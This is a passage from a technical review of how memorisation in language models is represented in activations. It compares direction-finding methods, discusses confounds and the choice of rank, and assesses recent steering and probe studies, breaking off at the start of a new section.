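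Differences of means are less exposed to this problem. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that subtracting one mean from another cancels any constant offset. But subtracting the same baseline from several means can also make the resulting directions overlap. Suppose two memorised texts have mean activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and ordinary text has the mean (0, 0, 1). The differences from ordinary text are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5 even though the texts' own means are perpendicular. A cosine of 0.6 between memorisation directions would therefore be weaker evidence of similarity between the memorised texts if researchers had computed all the directions against the same ordinary text.

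Whitening also changes cosines, and its effect depends on whether the vectors are displacements, such as differences of means, or probes. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), Yao, Li and Liu stress that these are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. In the table of four activations, the entries have variances of 1 and 4, so whitening halves the second entry. As displacements, (2, 1) and (2, −1) become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and their cosine rises from 0.6 to 0.88. For a probe to give the same readings on the whitened activations, its second entry must double, so as probes the vectors become (2, 2) and (2, −2), with a cosine of zero. This matches the correlation between the probes' readings on the original activations, so the two senses of "correlated" agree for probes after whitening. Zhang and colleagues whiten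 by background activations to find the directions for Gated Subspace Steering.

According to Yao and colleagues, any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves rank and span but can change cosines and the participation ratio. For the ten vectors above, one choice of coordinates would make them all perpendicular, with an effective rank of 10, and another would make them almost parallel, with an effective rank close to 1. The figure of 2.4 therefore depends on both the vectors and the Euclidean measure of angle.

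The choice also affects whether perpendicular directions count as separate findings. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) shows that several perpendicular steering vectors can each be useful even if only one change to the activations is ideal. Suppose the ideal change is (1, 1), and squared errors in the second entry count four times as much as those in the first. The best vector perpendicular to (1, 1) is then (−0.6, 0.6), which reduces the weighted error by 36%. If both entries counted equally, no perpendicular vector would reduce the error. A second steering vector that works is therefore weak evidence for a second dimension of memorisation.

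*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that training doesn't determine which measure of angle is right. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its final activation with a vector for that token, called an unembedding vector. Multiplying all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix, and the activations by its inverse transpose, changes the angles between the unembedding vectors but leaves the predictions, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

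They propose choosing the measure by meaning. Concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as English or French and male or female, should be perpendicular. Under some assumptions, this leads to a family of possible measures, from which they take the simplest:

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y,

where γ is the unembedding vector of a random word in the vocabulary. They call this a causal inner product. With it, most pairs among 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B came out nearly perpendicular, while related concepts often did not.

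This is weaker support than it seems. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Whitening may produce it, and random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway. Park and colleagues also don't cover the activations of intermediate layers, where most memorisation research is done, so we can't assume their inner product applies to the ten directions.

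### Comparing subspaces

Principal angles are used to compare two subspaces because each subspace contains vectors pointing in many directions, so a single cosine is not enough. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspace, and the process ends when the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. If the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles.

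For example, suppose one plane is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The planes share a line, so the first principal angle is zero. The second has a cosine of 0.6, so it is about 53 degrees.

The average squared cosine summarises the overlap in one number, here (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards particular languages, uses this number to check whether a subspace stays the same when recomputed from resampled data. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of only 0.002.

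Pairs of subspaces that are related in different ways can have the same average overlap. Two ten-dimensional subspaces have an overlap of 0.1 if they share one direction exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, but also if all ten principal angles are about 72 degrees. If directions from a fresh set of memorised texts gave the first pattern, they would confirm only the shared direction. The individual angles distinguish the two cases, but like cosines, they depend on the choice of metric.

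Principal angles compare the subspaces themselves, so it doesn't matter which directions researchers use to describe each one. The plane that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and either pair describes it equally well. If Q holds one perpendicular set of unit vectors and R is a rotation, the projection is the same for both sets:

(QR)(QR)ᵀ = QRRᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ.

Projecting out a subspace has the same effect on the model whichever set of directions researchers use to span it. The choice matters only if a method treats the directions separately, for instance by applying a threshold to each one.

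An extra criterion can single out some directions. Ranking them by their share of the squared length picks out the direction the ten vectors share, because its eigenvalue of 6.4 is much larger than the others. The ranking can't separate the remaining nine, because their eigenvalues are equal. In real data, sampling noise would break the tie, and a different sample could give nine quite different directions in the same subspace. A researcher would therefore need evidence beyond the subspace itself to name one of them "phone numbers".

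## How a subspace is found in activations and its rank chosen

The ten directions in the earlier examples were given in advance. In practice, researchers have to extract directions from activations, and their method affects both what the directions mean and how many there are. The four methods below are more general than LEACE and INLP, which are tools for erasing a property.

All four can start from the same design. A researcher collects texts that a language model has memorised under the (n,k) definition and pairs each with a similar text the model fails to reproduce. The researcher then gives the model the first 32 tokens of each text and records one layer's activation at the last of these tokens, just before any recitation would begin.

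### Difference of means

The difference of means is the simplest method. It needs labels but not pairs, and with two groups it gives one direction. That direction also includes any average difference in topic or length between the groups. To get a subspace, the researcher has to divide the memorised texts into kinds, such as licences and phone numbers, and compute a direction for each.

The averages also contain sampling noise. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries, each with a variance of 1 within each group, and memorisation shifts them by a vector of length 3. With 100 texts per group, the noise in the difference between the two averages has a typical length of √(2 × 4,096/100), or about 9, which is three times the length of the shift. The estimated direction therefore has a cosine of about 0.31 with the true one. With 10,000 texts per group, the cosine is about 0.96.

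### Principal components of paired differences

*Representation Engineering* (2023) subtracts one activation from the other in each pair and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The first k directions span a k-dimensional subspace.

PCA normally begins by subtracting the vectors' mean, which here would remove the difference that the pairs share. Suppose four pairs have the differences (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). Every memorised text is 2 higher than its partner on the first entry, while on the second it is 1 higher in two pairs and 1 lower in the other two. Subtracting the mean, (2, 0), leaves only the variation in the second entry, so PCA would return (0, 1) and miss the consistent difference in the first. *Representation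 Engineering* avoids this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The vectors become (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1), their mean is zero, and the first component is (1, 0).

In general, if the differences have mean δ and covariance matrix S, and the reversals bring the mean to zero, PCA finds the leading eigenvectors of

δδᵀ + S.

The first term comes from the shift the pairs share, and S comes from how the pairs differ from one another. Poor matching makes S larger. If the second entries above were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the first component would be (0, 1), even though memorised texts are no higher on that entry on average. This fits the observation in *Representation Engineering* that pairing works better when the two members are alike except for the property of interest. For the same reason, the second or third component may have nothing to do with memorisation.

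The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researcher has to decide which direction represents "memorised". *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025), which looks for a direction from slow to fast reasoning, fits the component on 4,000 pairs, half of them reversed. It flips the component's sign if the slow-to-fast differences have a negative average projection onto it. It then uses another 2,000 pairs to check that the component can tell the two orders apart.

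### Distributed alignment search

Neither of these methods tests what the model does with the activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built such a test into the search itself. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), needs a hypothesis about some variable that the network computes, and many pairs of inputs called a base and a source. For each pair, the hypothesis gives the output to expect if the variable had its value from the source and everything else stayed as in the base. The search repeats five steps:

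1. Run the network on both inputs and record the two activations.
2. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k entries of the rotated base activation with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run on the base.
5. Adjust R, leaving the network alone, so that the output moves closer to the expected one.

The first k rows of R span the subspace. Its score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the expected output.

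To show why the rotation is necessary, Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two entries, and outputs yes if the sum is above 1.8. The input (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and gives no, while (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28) and gives yes. Replacing the first input of (0, 1) with the first input of (1, 1) should therefore change the output to yes. But copying the first entry of the rotated activation gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to only 1.54, so the output stays no. Rotating both activations back by 20 degrees before copying recovers the original inputs, and the replacement then changes the output to yes.

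In the memorisation design, the meaning of the subspace depends on the expected outputs that the researcher chooses. To look for content, the researcher could use memorised texts as both base and source, and expect the source's next token. To look for a recitation state, the researcher could use a memorised base and expect recitation to stop when the source is unmemorised and continue when the source is another memorised text. The second condition is important because almost any damage to the activations can stop an exact recitation. The reverse experiment isn't possible, since no swap can make a model recite a text it hasn't stored.

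A subspace can reach perfect accuracy without representing the intended variable. In the language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with 100% accuracy that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search inside this subspace split it almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words. The same search did not find such a split in a network that had learned to compare objects for equality, which suggests that this network did represent the relation. A subspace for "recitation" might likewise hold the identities of the texts used to find it. A swap can also produce the expected output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

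DAS usually needs a lot of data. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains on 10,000 swaps and keeps others for evaluation. The researcher also has to choose the size of the subspace, k, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns it through adjustable masks.

### Neighbour distance minimisation

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) presents neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), which divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces without labels or a hypothesis. NDM relies on many variables taking only one value at a time. For example, the previous token may be "the" or "a", but not both.

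Suppose a network stores two independent variables with ten possible values each. In a subspace that holds one of them, the activations form ten clusters, so each activation has a close neighbour. If a subspace mixes the two, the same number of activations could be spread over a hundred clusters, and the nearest neighbour is typically further away. NDM therefore rotates the space, cuts it into equal blocks, finds each activation's nearest neighbour within each block, and adjusts the rotation to shorten these distances. It periodically estimates the mutual information between blocks and merges those that are too dependent on each other.

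Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small with five pieces of information that earlier research had traced through the network. They replaced the activation in one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces matter equally and close to 1 if only one matters. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for subspaces built from sparse autoencoder directions. In the test on comparing years, replacing the activation in one 64-dimensional subspace out of 13 lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, and the next largest drop was 5 points.

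Huang and Hahn also gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompts containing false claims, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. One 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model answered from stored knowledge, and a different 64-dimensional subspace affected whether it copied the claim. They advise caution because nobody has mapped the underlying circuits, but the separation is still relevant to recall mode and to telling recitation from copying.

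For the memorisation design, the researcher would run NDM on activations from both groups and use the labels only afterwards, to test whether swapping one of the subspaces stops recitation. A subspace that passed this test would be harder to dismiss as a product of the labels. But NDM as Huang and Hahn ran it on language models can't distinguish one direction from eight, because it starts with blocks of 32 dimensions and only merges them. The number of subspaces also depends on the merging threshold. At one layer of GPT-2, raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the number from 9 to 15. Activations from one collection of web text also gave worse partitions than those from another.

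### Topic, length, frequency and predictability

Any of these methods can pick up something that merely accompanies memorisation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which removes parts of a model to reduce recitation, builds a "matched" control set by sampling an equal number of texts that the model doesn't reproduce exactly. This matches the groups in size, but not necessarily in other ways.

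Activations contain plenty of other information that could separate memorised texts from controls. In one layer of GPT-2, Huang and Hahn found different subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. If most memorised texts are licences and most controls are news stories, a "memorisation direction" may just detect legal language. Pairing memorised licences with control licences helps prevent this. If the memorised prompts are longer than the controls, the direction may detect position. The researcher can prevent this by cutting all prompts to the same number of tokens.

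The choice of control text depends on the kind of memorisation. Models are more likely to memorise texts that they see often in training, so the best control for a recitation state is a text that the model saw equally often but can't recite. For a training trace, the researcher wants to detect exposure itself, so the control has to be absent from the training data.

*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, filters out repetitive passages to exclude text that is merely predictable. It identifies them by their type-token ratio, the number of different tokens divided by the total. This catches a long row of zeros but would miss "1 2 3 4 5", which is predictable even though every token is different.

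Zhang and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that knows the same kind of text but has seen less of the texts in question. Their score for each token is

ω = log p(token | model) − log p(token | reference).

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", the model and the reference model both predict "is". If they give it probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94, its score is 0.01. If the model gives the number a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.001, the number's score is 6.8. Zhang and colleagues tested the score in experiments that controlled whether particular sequences were in the training data. Scores from one pair of models identified, with an AUC of 0.95, the tokens whose predictions by a different, larger model improved most when their sequence was in its training data. The model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.48, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues caution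 that a high score on an isolated token can also reflect legitimate learning.

A researcher who controls the training data can avoid most of the matching by writing a set of texts, putting a random half into the training data a fixed number of times, and keeping the other half as controls. Topic, length and predictability then differ between the halves only by chance. As a further check, the researcher could train a second model on the other half. A direction that detects topic would sort the texts the same way in both models, whereas one that detects exposure should sort them the opposite way in the second model.

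Random insertion controls which texts the model is trained on, but not which of them it memorises. If the model can recite only some of the inserted texts, those are probably the easier ones, and comparing them with the rest makes predictability a confound again. It is safer to repeat the inserted texts until the model can recite nearly all of them, then compare the full set with all the controls. Even then, texts added late in training may leave different traces than texts in the original data.

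### Choosing the rank

A larger subspace will nearly always look better on the texts used for fitting. Geiger and colleagues report accuracies of 0.88, 0.97 and 1.00 for intervention sizes of 1, 2 and 8 in a small network with 16 neurons per layer. These are scores on the training data from the best of three runs, so we can't tell from them how many dimensions the network needs.

Overfitting can happen even at rank one. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decides which of two numbers is larger. A single direction fitted on 16 examples reached an accuracy of 1.000 on those examples but only 0.688 on new ones, so they used 128 examples for fitting and 400 others for evaluation. Activations in this model have 3,584 entries, so even one direction has thousands of adjustable numbers.

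The memorised texts should therefore go into three sets: one to fit subspaces of rank 1, 2, 4 and 8, one to choose between them, and one to report the final result. Near-duplicates have to stay together, or the same licence may turn up in both the fitting and the test set. The researcher should also test kinds of text that played no part in the fitting. The following invented figures give the share of memorised texts that a model stops reciting after an intervention at each rank:

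| Rank | Fitting texts | New texts, same kinds | New texts, other kinds | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% | 55% | 1% |
| 2 | 71% | 68% | 56% | 1% |
| 4 | 83% | 74% | 55% | 2% |
| 8 | 95% | 73% | 54% | 3% |

Rank eight does best on the fitting texts, but ranks above four give no gain on new texts of the same kinds. With 400 texts, the standard error of these percentages is about 2 points, so the difference between 74% and 73% is within sampling error. On other kinds of text, one direction works as well as eight. Plausibly, one direction represents something common to all recitation, and the next few represent something specific to licences or phone numbers.

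The random column shows the effect of an arbitrary intervention of the same rank, but it is a weak control because a random eight-dimensional subspace contains on average only 8/3,584, or 0.2%, of an activation's squared length. Larger interventions do more damage even when they are unrelated to memorisation. In Huang and Hahn's tests, subspaces made from ordinary principal components scored up to 0.38 on average, well above the 0.21 for random ones. A stricter control would use random subspaces in which the activations vary as much as they do in the fitted one, or repeat the whole fit with shuffled labels. An intervention that wrecks the model will also stop recitation, so the researcher needs to measure the loss on ordinary text as well.

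### What it means when a refit gives a different direction

Hindupur and colleagues repeated the DAS fit for only one direction, using one additional random starting point. For two-digit numbers, the two resulting directions had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.99, and both had an accuracy of 0.94 on new examples. For three-digit numbers, the similarity was 0.82 and the accuracies were 0.86 and 0.80.

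A cosine of 0.82 is an angle of about 35 degrees. Two random directions would be much further apart, so the two fits found something in common. This could happen if the model represents three-digit numbers in a plane and each fit found a different line in it, but it could also happen with only one relevant direction.

Suppose the model uses only the direction a, and a fit returns a direction p at an angle θ to it. If the two activations don't differ along the part of p perpendicular to a, swapping along p changes the value on a by cos²θ of the full amount. Two fits on opposite sides of a, each 17.5 degrees away, would be 35 degrees apart, and each would make 91% of the full change. This would often be enough to flip the answer, so training would favour a only weakly over either of them. One fit may also be worse than the other, as the gap between 0.86 and 0.80 suggests.

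A researcher can test whether a second dimension matters by fitting a rank-two subspace and checking whether it does better on new examples. They can also swap activations only along the part of the second direction that is perpendicular to the first, which has a length of 0.57 when the cosine is 0.82. If the answer stays the same, the two directions probably differed because the fit didn't determine the direction precisely. A changed answer makes a second dimension more plausible, although swapping along a perpendicular direction can also change the answer when the measure of angle is poor.

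The instability undermines any detailed interpretation of a single fitted direction. If two equally good directions are 35 degrees apart, a researcher can't conclude much from which tokens or neurons align best with one of them. For subspaces of higher rank, the principal angles between refits show which part is stable.

Agreement between refits is weak evidence if they use the same texts. The difference of means has no random starting point, so recomputing it on the same data always gives a cosine of 1, even if the direction is only noise. Refitting on fresh texts from the same source would reveal noise but not a confound. If the memorised texts in every sample are mostly licences, for example, every refit will find the same direction for legal language.

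## Evidence for a single memorisation direction

Hong and colleagues make the most direct case for a single direction, using the difference of means. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of four model families (LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-7B).

They took their questions from published test sets. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, so they asked GPT-4o, another language model, to score each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and split the set at 0.5 into a memory group and a reasoning group. They added GSM8K and its multilingual counterpart, MGSM, to the reasoning group, and PopQA, which asks for facts, and the humanities questions from C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, to the memory group. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer.

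In all eight models, reasoning questions mostly had positive values along the direction and memory questions mostly had negative ones, especially in the middle layers. The same direction separated the two groups across subjects, languages and question formats, so it doesn't just detect mathematics or English. It could still detect another feature that reasoning questions share, such as asking for a calculation. The method takes the difference between the two group means, which is always a single direction, so it could not have found a subspace with more dimensions even if there was one.

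### What the correlations show

Hong and colleagues also compared the scores GPT-4o gave the MMLU-Pro questions with the activations' projections onto the direction. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank everything in the same order, was 0.840 for base LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 for base Mistral-7B. They conclude that reasoning and memorisation lie on a spectrum.

A direction that only sorted questions into two groups could produce correlations this high. Suppose the direction places the half of the questions with high scores above the half with low scores, but orders the questions within each half at random. Differences between the halves account for three quarters of the variance in rank, so the correlation is 0.75. If GPT-4o gave all the questions within each half the same score, the correlation would be 0.87. Programming problems are better evidence for a spectrum, because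 they probably need both memory and reasoning and they fell near the boundary between the groups.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4o scores the question rather than how the model answers it. A model that has memorised a worked solution can recall the answer to a question that scores 1. The direction might therefore represent the kind of answer a question calls for, whether or not the model reasons. Only steering can show that the direction affects how the model answers.

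### Steering between recall and reasoning

To steer the models, Hong and colleagues added the direction, multiplied by a number α, to every token's activation at one layer. They used a positive α for reasoning datasets and a negative one for memory datasets, and tuned its size on validation questions. The table gives the base models' percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

| Dataset | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
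|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, memory | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval, humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

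Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and never fell. The gains averaged 7.8 points on the two halves of MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on the other four datasets. The results don't include a comparison with a random direction whose α was tuned equally well, so it's hard to tell how much of a one-point gain comes from the tuning.

Varying α in both directions on the same questions is a better test. Hong and colleagues did this with GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with the numbers and other details changed. This experiment most closely matches their definition of memorisation as poor generalisation.

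In all four models, raising α from zero improved accuracy on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. Lowering it reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where accuracy rose slightly at α = −0.05, and improved accuracy on the memory half of MMLU-Pro. One would expect this if the direction shifted the models between reasoning and recall, and if they had seen GSM8K in training. But Hong and colleagues inferred that exposure from the accuracies, and the GSM-Symbolic versions might also be harder for some other reason, since they come from only 100 problems. OLMo2's training data is public, so someone could check it for GSM8K.

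Another test used 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B got wrong and whose activations fell on the opposite side of the boundary from GPT-4o's label. One question was how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. The model calculated a quarter of the original speed. When steered towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency. Steering corrected 21% of the 184 answers, but accuracy could not have fallen because the set contained only wrong answers.

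Nothing in these experiments measures whether a model reproduces a training text.

### The same method applied to idioms

Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, applied the method to idioms, whose meaning a reader can remember or work out from context. Their dataset has 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. One of the five tasks gives the model only the idiom and asks what it means. The other four add a sentence or a dialogue, and two of these also supply the English meaning.

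They steered two models with directions computed from either idiom prompts or MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives the gain in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over all five tasks.

| Model | Source of direction | Towards memorisation | Towards reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Idioms | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Idioms | 0.64 | 0.40 |
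| Qwen-3 4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Steering in either direction helped on average, and steering towards memorisation helped slightly more. If the direction traded recall against reasoning, steering one way should have helped with some tasks and hurt with others. Almheiri and colleagues conclude that memorisation and reasoning are "not cleanly separable". They suggest that the model uses remembered meanings as candidates and chooses between them based on the context.

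However, the gains are too small to support a strong conclusion. Almheiri and colleagues tried 15 or more layers and reported the best one separately for each language, task, source and type of steering. Even a useless direction would usually appear to help under this procedure. If steering changed accuracy at random by about half a point at each layer, the best of 15 independent layers would show an average gain of 0.9 points. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the expected gain would be lower, but the reported averages are also below 0.9. Most of the languages have only about 100 idioms, so in the task that gives only the idiom, one more correct answer raises accuracy by about a point.

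### A signature shared by memorised texts

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for a property that activations share across texts that models can recite, such as the MIT software licence. They call this property a cross-sequence memorisation signature.

Each memorised text had a control, written in a similar style, that the model could not reproduce. The licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". Placing 24 neutral openings in front of each text gave 24 activations per text. At each layer, a linear probe was trained to separate memorised texts from controls, with one memorised text and its control left out, and then tested on that pair. This was repeated for every memorised text, and the accuracies were averaged.

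A probe might pass this test by detecting ordinary differences between two sets of passages. To allow for this, Rupa and Andy wrote a second set of controls, measured how well a probe could separate the two control sets, and subtracted that accuracy from the accuracy on the original test. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, accuracy was 0.992 on the original test and 0.455 on the two control sets, a gap of 0.537.

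| Model | Memorised texts | Mean gap over layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.347 | 0.537 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | 0.191 | 0.449 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.297 | 0.471 |

Some of the gap comes from the wording of the texts. An untrained copy of Pythia-70M, which can't have memorised anything, had a mean gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model on the same seven texts. The deeper layers provide better evidence, because the untrained model's gap disappeared by the last layer, while the trained model's gap peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer.

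Both controls for the MIT licence refuse permission, so comparing them with each other would not reveal a direction that separates granting permission from refusing it. When Rupa and Andy matched the vocabulary of memorised and control texts, the probe's accuracy on new texts was only 0.64 to 0.73 from the second layer onwards.

The largest test used training documents as controls instead of hand-written ones. It ranked 4,000 documents from Pythia's training data by how well Pythia-70M predicted them, then compared the top 30, with 98% of tokens correct, with documents from the bottom, with about 35% correct. The gap reached 0.413. Because all these documents were in the training data, the probe can't have been detecting whether the model had seen them, but it could have been detecting how predictable they were. Cooper and colleagues found the same confound in the greedy test.

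The signature also did not transfer to text that Rupa and Andy added themselves. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it could recite an invented string, then applied a probe trained on the naturally memorised texts. In nearly every layer, the probe did no better than chance on the new string. Five invented strings also shared no detectable signature. If a single direction represented everything a model has memorised, the signature should have appeared in these strings too.

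### Removing the signature's direction

Rupa and Andy next tested whether Pythia-70M needs this direction to recite memorised text. They projected the probe's direction out of the residual stream at the fourth layer, which reduced the gap there from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the text, and the average probability of a memorised token (the geometric mean over a text) fell by at most 11%.

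They infer that the signature and the mechanism of recitation use separate directions. This is plausible, but the intervention was weak. Removing the best probe's direction can leave much of the difference between two groups in place, as the earlier two-entry example showed. Later layers also partly restored the gap. Removing the difference of means at every layer would be a stronger test. Zhang and colleagues do suppress recitation with rank-one interventions, though they whiten the activations before choosing a direction.

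Rupa and Andy's main method, probe-geometry alignment, retrains the model so that the probe's direction no longer separates the groups. For a memorised text with activation m, a control with activation c, and the probe's direction w at that layer, the penalty is

(w·(m − c))².

The training loss adds the average of this penalty over pairs and layers to the ordinary prediction loss, which helps keep the model from getting worse at other text. The penalty constrains one number per layer for each pair, so the rest of the activation can change freely.

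The method is rank-one at each step but not over the whole run, because the signature moves as the model changes. On Pythia-70M, the method fits a new direction every 25 steps, so a 200-step run can constrain eight different directions at each layer.

Alignment suppressed recitation much more than projection had. In Pythia-70M, the average probability of a memorised token fell to about 4% of its original value, while perplexity on other text (lower is better) rose from 191 to 216. In Mistral-7B, the average probability of a memorised token fell to about 7% of its original value, but that of a token in other text also halved, which is a serious loss. These results don't show that recitation depends on the probe's direction, because retraining can reduce the penalty by changing the weights in many other ways.

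### When accuracy falls below chance

After alignment, a new probe in the last layer of Pythia-70M had an accuracy of 0.107. In the title of their May 2026 version, Rupa and Andy described such results as erasing the signature "below chance". In the later version, they explain that this is not erasure, because reversing the answers of a probe that is wrong 89.3% of the time gives an accuracy of 89.3%. With this correction, accuracy was 0.939 at the layer they treated in GPT-2 Medium and 0.583 at two of the layers they aligned in Mistral-7B.

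The corrected figures may in turn overstate what remains, because leaving out one text at a time can by itself push accuracy below chance. Suppose that, after alignment, three memorised texts differ from their controls by 2, −1 and −1 on some entry of the activation, so the average difference is zero. Leaving out the first text gives an average of −1, so the probe predicts that memorised texts are lower than their controls and gets the first one wrong. Leaving out either of the others gives an average of 0.5, so the probe predicts a higher value and is wrong again. Reversing its answers would make all three right, even though the texts have no shift in common.

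The samples are also small enough that high corrected accuracies can occur by chance. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels for Pythia-70M and took the best corrected accuracy over five layers, 5% of the results were 0.929 or higher. A corrected accuracy of 0.893 in one layer is therefore not strong evidence that the signature survived. The raw accuracy of 0.107 is not evidence that it disappeared, either.

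### Where one direction was not enough

For GPT-2 Medium, Rupa and Andy removed a two-dimensional subspace at layer 21. They had too few texts to determine a single direction with 1,024 entries, so they combined the difference between the group means with the difference between the groups' variances and took the two leading directions. The difference between the means gives only one direction, so the second depends on the variances. They used two dimensions because they lacked data, so their choice doesn't show that the signature is two-dimensional.

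In Pythia-70M, they also removed directions without retraining. After each removal, they trained a new probe on the treated activations and removed its direction too. A new probe's accuracy fell below 0.55 after four directions were removed. This is essentially the INLP procedure, so the count of four may overstate the dimension. On a small test network that they had already edited to stop it reciting, probe accuracy was still 0.656 after they removed 30 directions at every layer, and perplexity rose from 1.9 to 8.7.

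Removing one direction or four made little difference to Pythia-70M's scores on five standard benchmarks. The average change was −0.52 points with one direction removed and +0.19 with four. The largest change was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose 2.9 points with four directions removed. It fell 2.2 points with one removed. But Pythia-70M answered only 51.6% of these questions correctly before any removal, which is close to guessing, so BoolQ could hardly have shown any damage.

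### Traces of training

The same test network provides better evidence that memorisation can leave a trace after recitation stops. Rupa and Andy trained it to recite nine strings. They trained a second network on the same openings but changed the continuations every time, so that it had nothing fixed to memorise. Finally, they trained the first network to imitate the second one's predictions. Its probability of reciting the strings fell from 0.98 to less than 0.0001, but a probe could still separate their openings from the controls with 0.922 accuracy. In the second network, the best accuracy was 0.661. Both networks received the same texts, so the wording alone can't explain the difference.

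Activations can also carry information about when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a model on six similar datasets about named entities, one after another. Linear probes distinguished entities in early datasets from those in late ones with about 90% accuracy, including entities the probes had not been trained on.

The training trace could therefore represent the order in which a model saw entities, as well as whether it saw them. But every entity in the comparison had appeared in training, so the result doesn't show that a probe could distinguish them from entities the model had never seen. The comparison also uses only two labels, early and late, so the accuracy alone doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses for time.

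### Which kind of memorisation each result concerns

Hong and colleagues' direction and the idiom experiments both concern recall mode. In the idiom experiments, "memorisation" means interpreting a phrase correctly without help from the context. The recency probes concern the training trace.

It is harder to tell what Rupa and Andy's signature represents. Their hand-written controls were neither in the training data nor recitable, so that comparison can't show whether the signature is a trace of training or a state of recitation. Their comparison of training documents rules out exposure as an explanation and leaves recitation and predictability as possibilities. However, the test network kept its signature after it had stopped reciting, which is evidence for a trace. The signature may represent different things in different experiments, and the failure to transfer to invented strings makes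 this more likely.

None of these results concerns the content of a text. A probe that has to work on unseen texts can't rely on their content, so a single direction that passed this test would still not explain how the model distinguishes one memorised text from another.

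## Whether each memorised text has its own direction

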